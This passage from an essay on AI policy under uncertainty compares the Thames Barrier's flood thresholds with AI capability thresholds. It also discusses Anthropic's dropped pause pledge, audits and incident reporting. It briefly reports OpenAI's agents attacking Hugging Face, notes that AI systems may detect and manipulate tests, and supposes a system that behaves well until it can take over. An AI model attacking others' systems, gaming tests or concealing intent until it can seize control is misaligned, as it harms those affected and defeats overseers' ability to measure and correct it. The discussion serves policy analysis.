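The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is an example of this third kind of policy. The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates about 500 metres across, helps protect 1.4 million people in and around London from tidal floods. Engineers designed it to last until 2030. Sea level could rise up to 1.15 metres by 2100 in a high scenario, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), but nobody knows how fast it will rise. According to *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, planners therefore prepared several packages of work instead of committing to one, because the uncertainty was deep and mistakes would be costly and irreversible.

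*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* explains how flood planners decide when to act. They choose something to measure, such as sea level, and a threshold by which new defences must be ready. They then estimate when the threshold will be reached and subtract the time needed for planning and construction. Suppose the sea can rise another 30 centimetres before London needs new defences, and planning and building them takes 20 years. If planners expect the sea to rise one centimetre a year, they can wait until it has risen ten centimetres. If they expect one and a half centimetres a year, they have to start now.

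One threshold in *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) is an average of 50 closures of the Thames Barrier a year. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if staff close the barrier too often, they can't maintain it properly and it may become less reliable. Officials check the plan's indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, officials used the first full review to bring forward the deadline for improving the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding what to do about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Planners still haven't ruled out any of the options for replacing the barrier.

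AI leaves much less time to act. Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI systems can complete a month's work (167 hours) with 80% reliability, and the law takes two years to pass and enforce. If the task horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times in those two years, so the government would have to start when the horizon was 2.6 hours (167 ÷ 64). The best models had already passed that point by May 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the government can wait until it reaches about 15 hours.

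### Scenarios for 2030

Planners of this kind need a range of futures to prepare for. The writers of the safety report use four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, developed. They consider all four plausible:

| Progress by 2030 | What AI systems can do | Historical comparison |
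|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help and unreliable results | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Useful work as assistants, including on computers and the web | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, with broad goals of their own to pursue | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

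The Government Office for Science published five scenarios four months later, and progress doesn't stop in any of them. Its earlier set dated from 2023, but the office didn't publish it until April 2025. Officials replaced that set 14 months later because AI, investment and world politics had changed so much.

Any short list of scenarios can leave out what actually happens. For the 2023 set, officials chose five uncertain factors and two extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They cut these to 13 that seemed coherent, and experts voted for the final five. Scenarios this broad also can't include every important event, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face a month after the second set came out. The officials didn't estimate how likely each scenario was. That avoids false precision, but a department that can't prepare for all five still has to guess which matter most.

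### A promise to pause

Anthropic tried to create something like a flood threshold for AI with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy was built on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards. If it couldn't get them ready in time, it would pause.

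This partly worked. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, and it says it has taken precautions when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But on 24 February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also been slow to act.

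Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers may set the pace. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged whether a threshold had been crossed and also had to bear the consequences if it had.

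The pledge was always weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why any other company should now make such a commitment.

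Anyone who relied on the pledge in 2023 was also forecasting that Anthropic would still be willing to stop years later, whatever its rivals and the government did. The February version commits the company to delay only if it has a significant lead, or if there is strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures, so a forecaster has to predict the competitors too. The policy may also change. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February.

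*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company said it might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the decision. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although one might expect investors to dislike delays. A forecaster who trusted the pledge in 2023 would have been wrong by February 2026, and wrong again by December if they had then concluded that Anthropic would never slow down voluntarily.

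### Who takes the measurements?

A trigger is useful only if people can reliably measure whether it has been reached. Anthropic's February policy sets a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. METR's estimate for October was also about double, but it was very uncertain and used a different period for comparison, so it can't establish whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, a problem London's planners don't face when they measure sea level.

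Outside auditors would at least remove the company's control over the result. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt to AI development but wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. As of February, Anthropic's own policy requires an outside review of its risk reports only when the models are extremely capable and the company has removed a significant amount from the public version. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the value of such access but also its limits, since the company kept most of the best evidence secret.

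Nolan reports that Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, so 14 days leaves little time to find a subtler problem.

Governments could also require companies to report incidents and near misses to a shared body, as pilots do. A shared system might have helped OpenAI trace the July attack to its own agents sooner. There is hardly any evidence yet on how well this would work for AI, beyond the comparison with aviation. But reporting and audits are fairly cheap and could be useful whether progress slows or accelerates, so a government would lose little if its forecast were wrong.

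### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to act. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, many businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town can plan its streets around buses before it has any suburbs, but not after most people have moved to places they can reach only by car.

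Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later, and London's planners do this by keeping their options open. A company that sells access to an AI model can withdraw it if something goes wrong. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. But delay can also have irreversible effects. People may die waiting for a new medicine, and a careful company that loses its lead may not get it back.

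Correcting mistakes later is no help if the first one kills everyone. London's planners track flood risk by counting flood barrier closures, which increase long before water comes over the walls. Developers could likewise count smaller failures if dangerous AI systems first misbehave in smaller ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But a system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, leaving no near misses to count. In that case, developers would have to stop at some level of ability before they had seen any harm, and they would need a forecast to choose the level.
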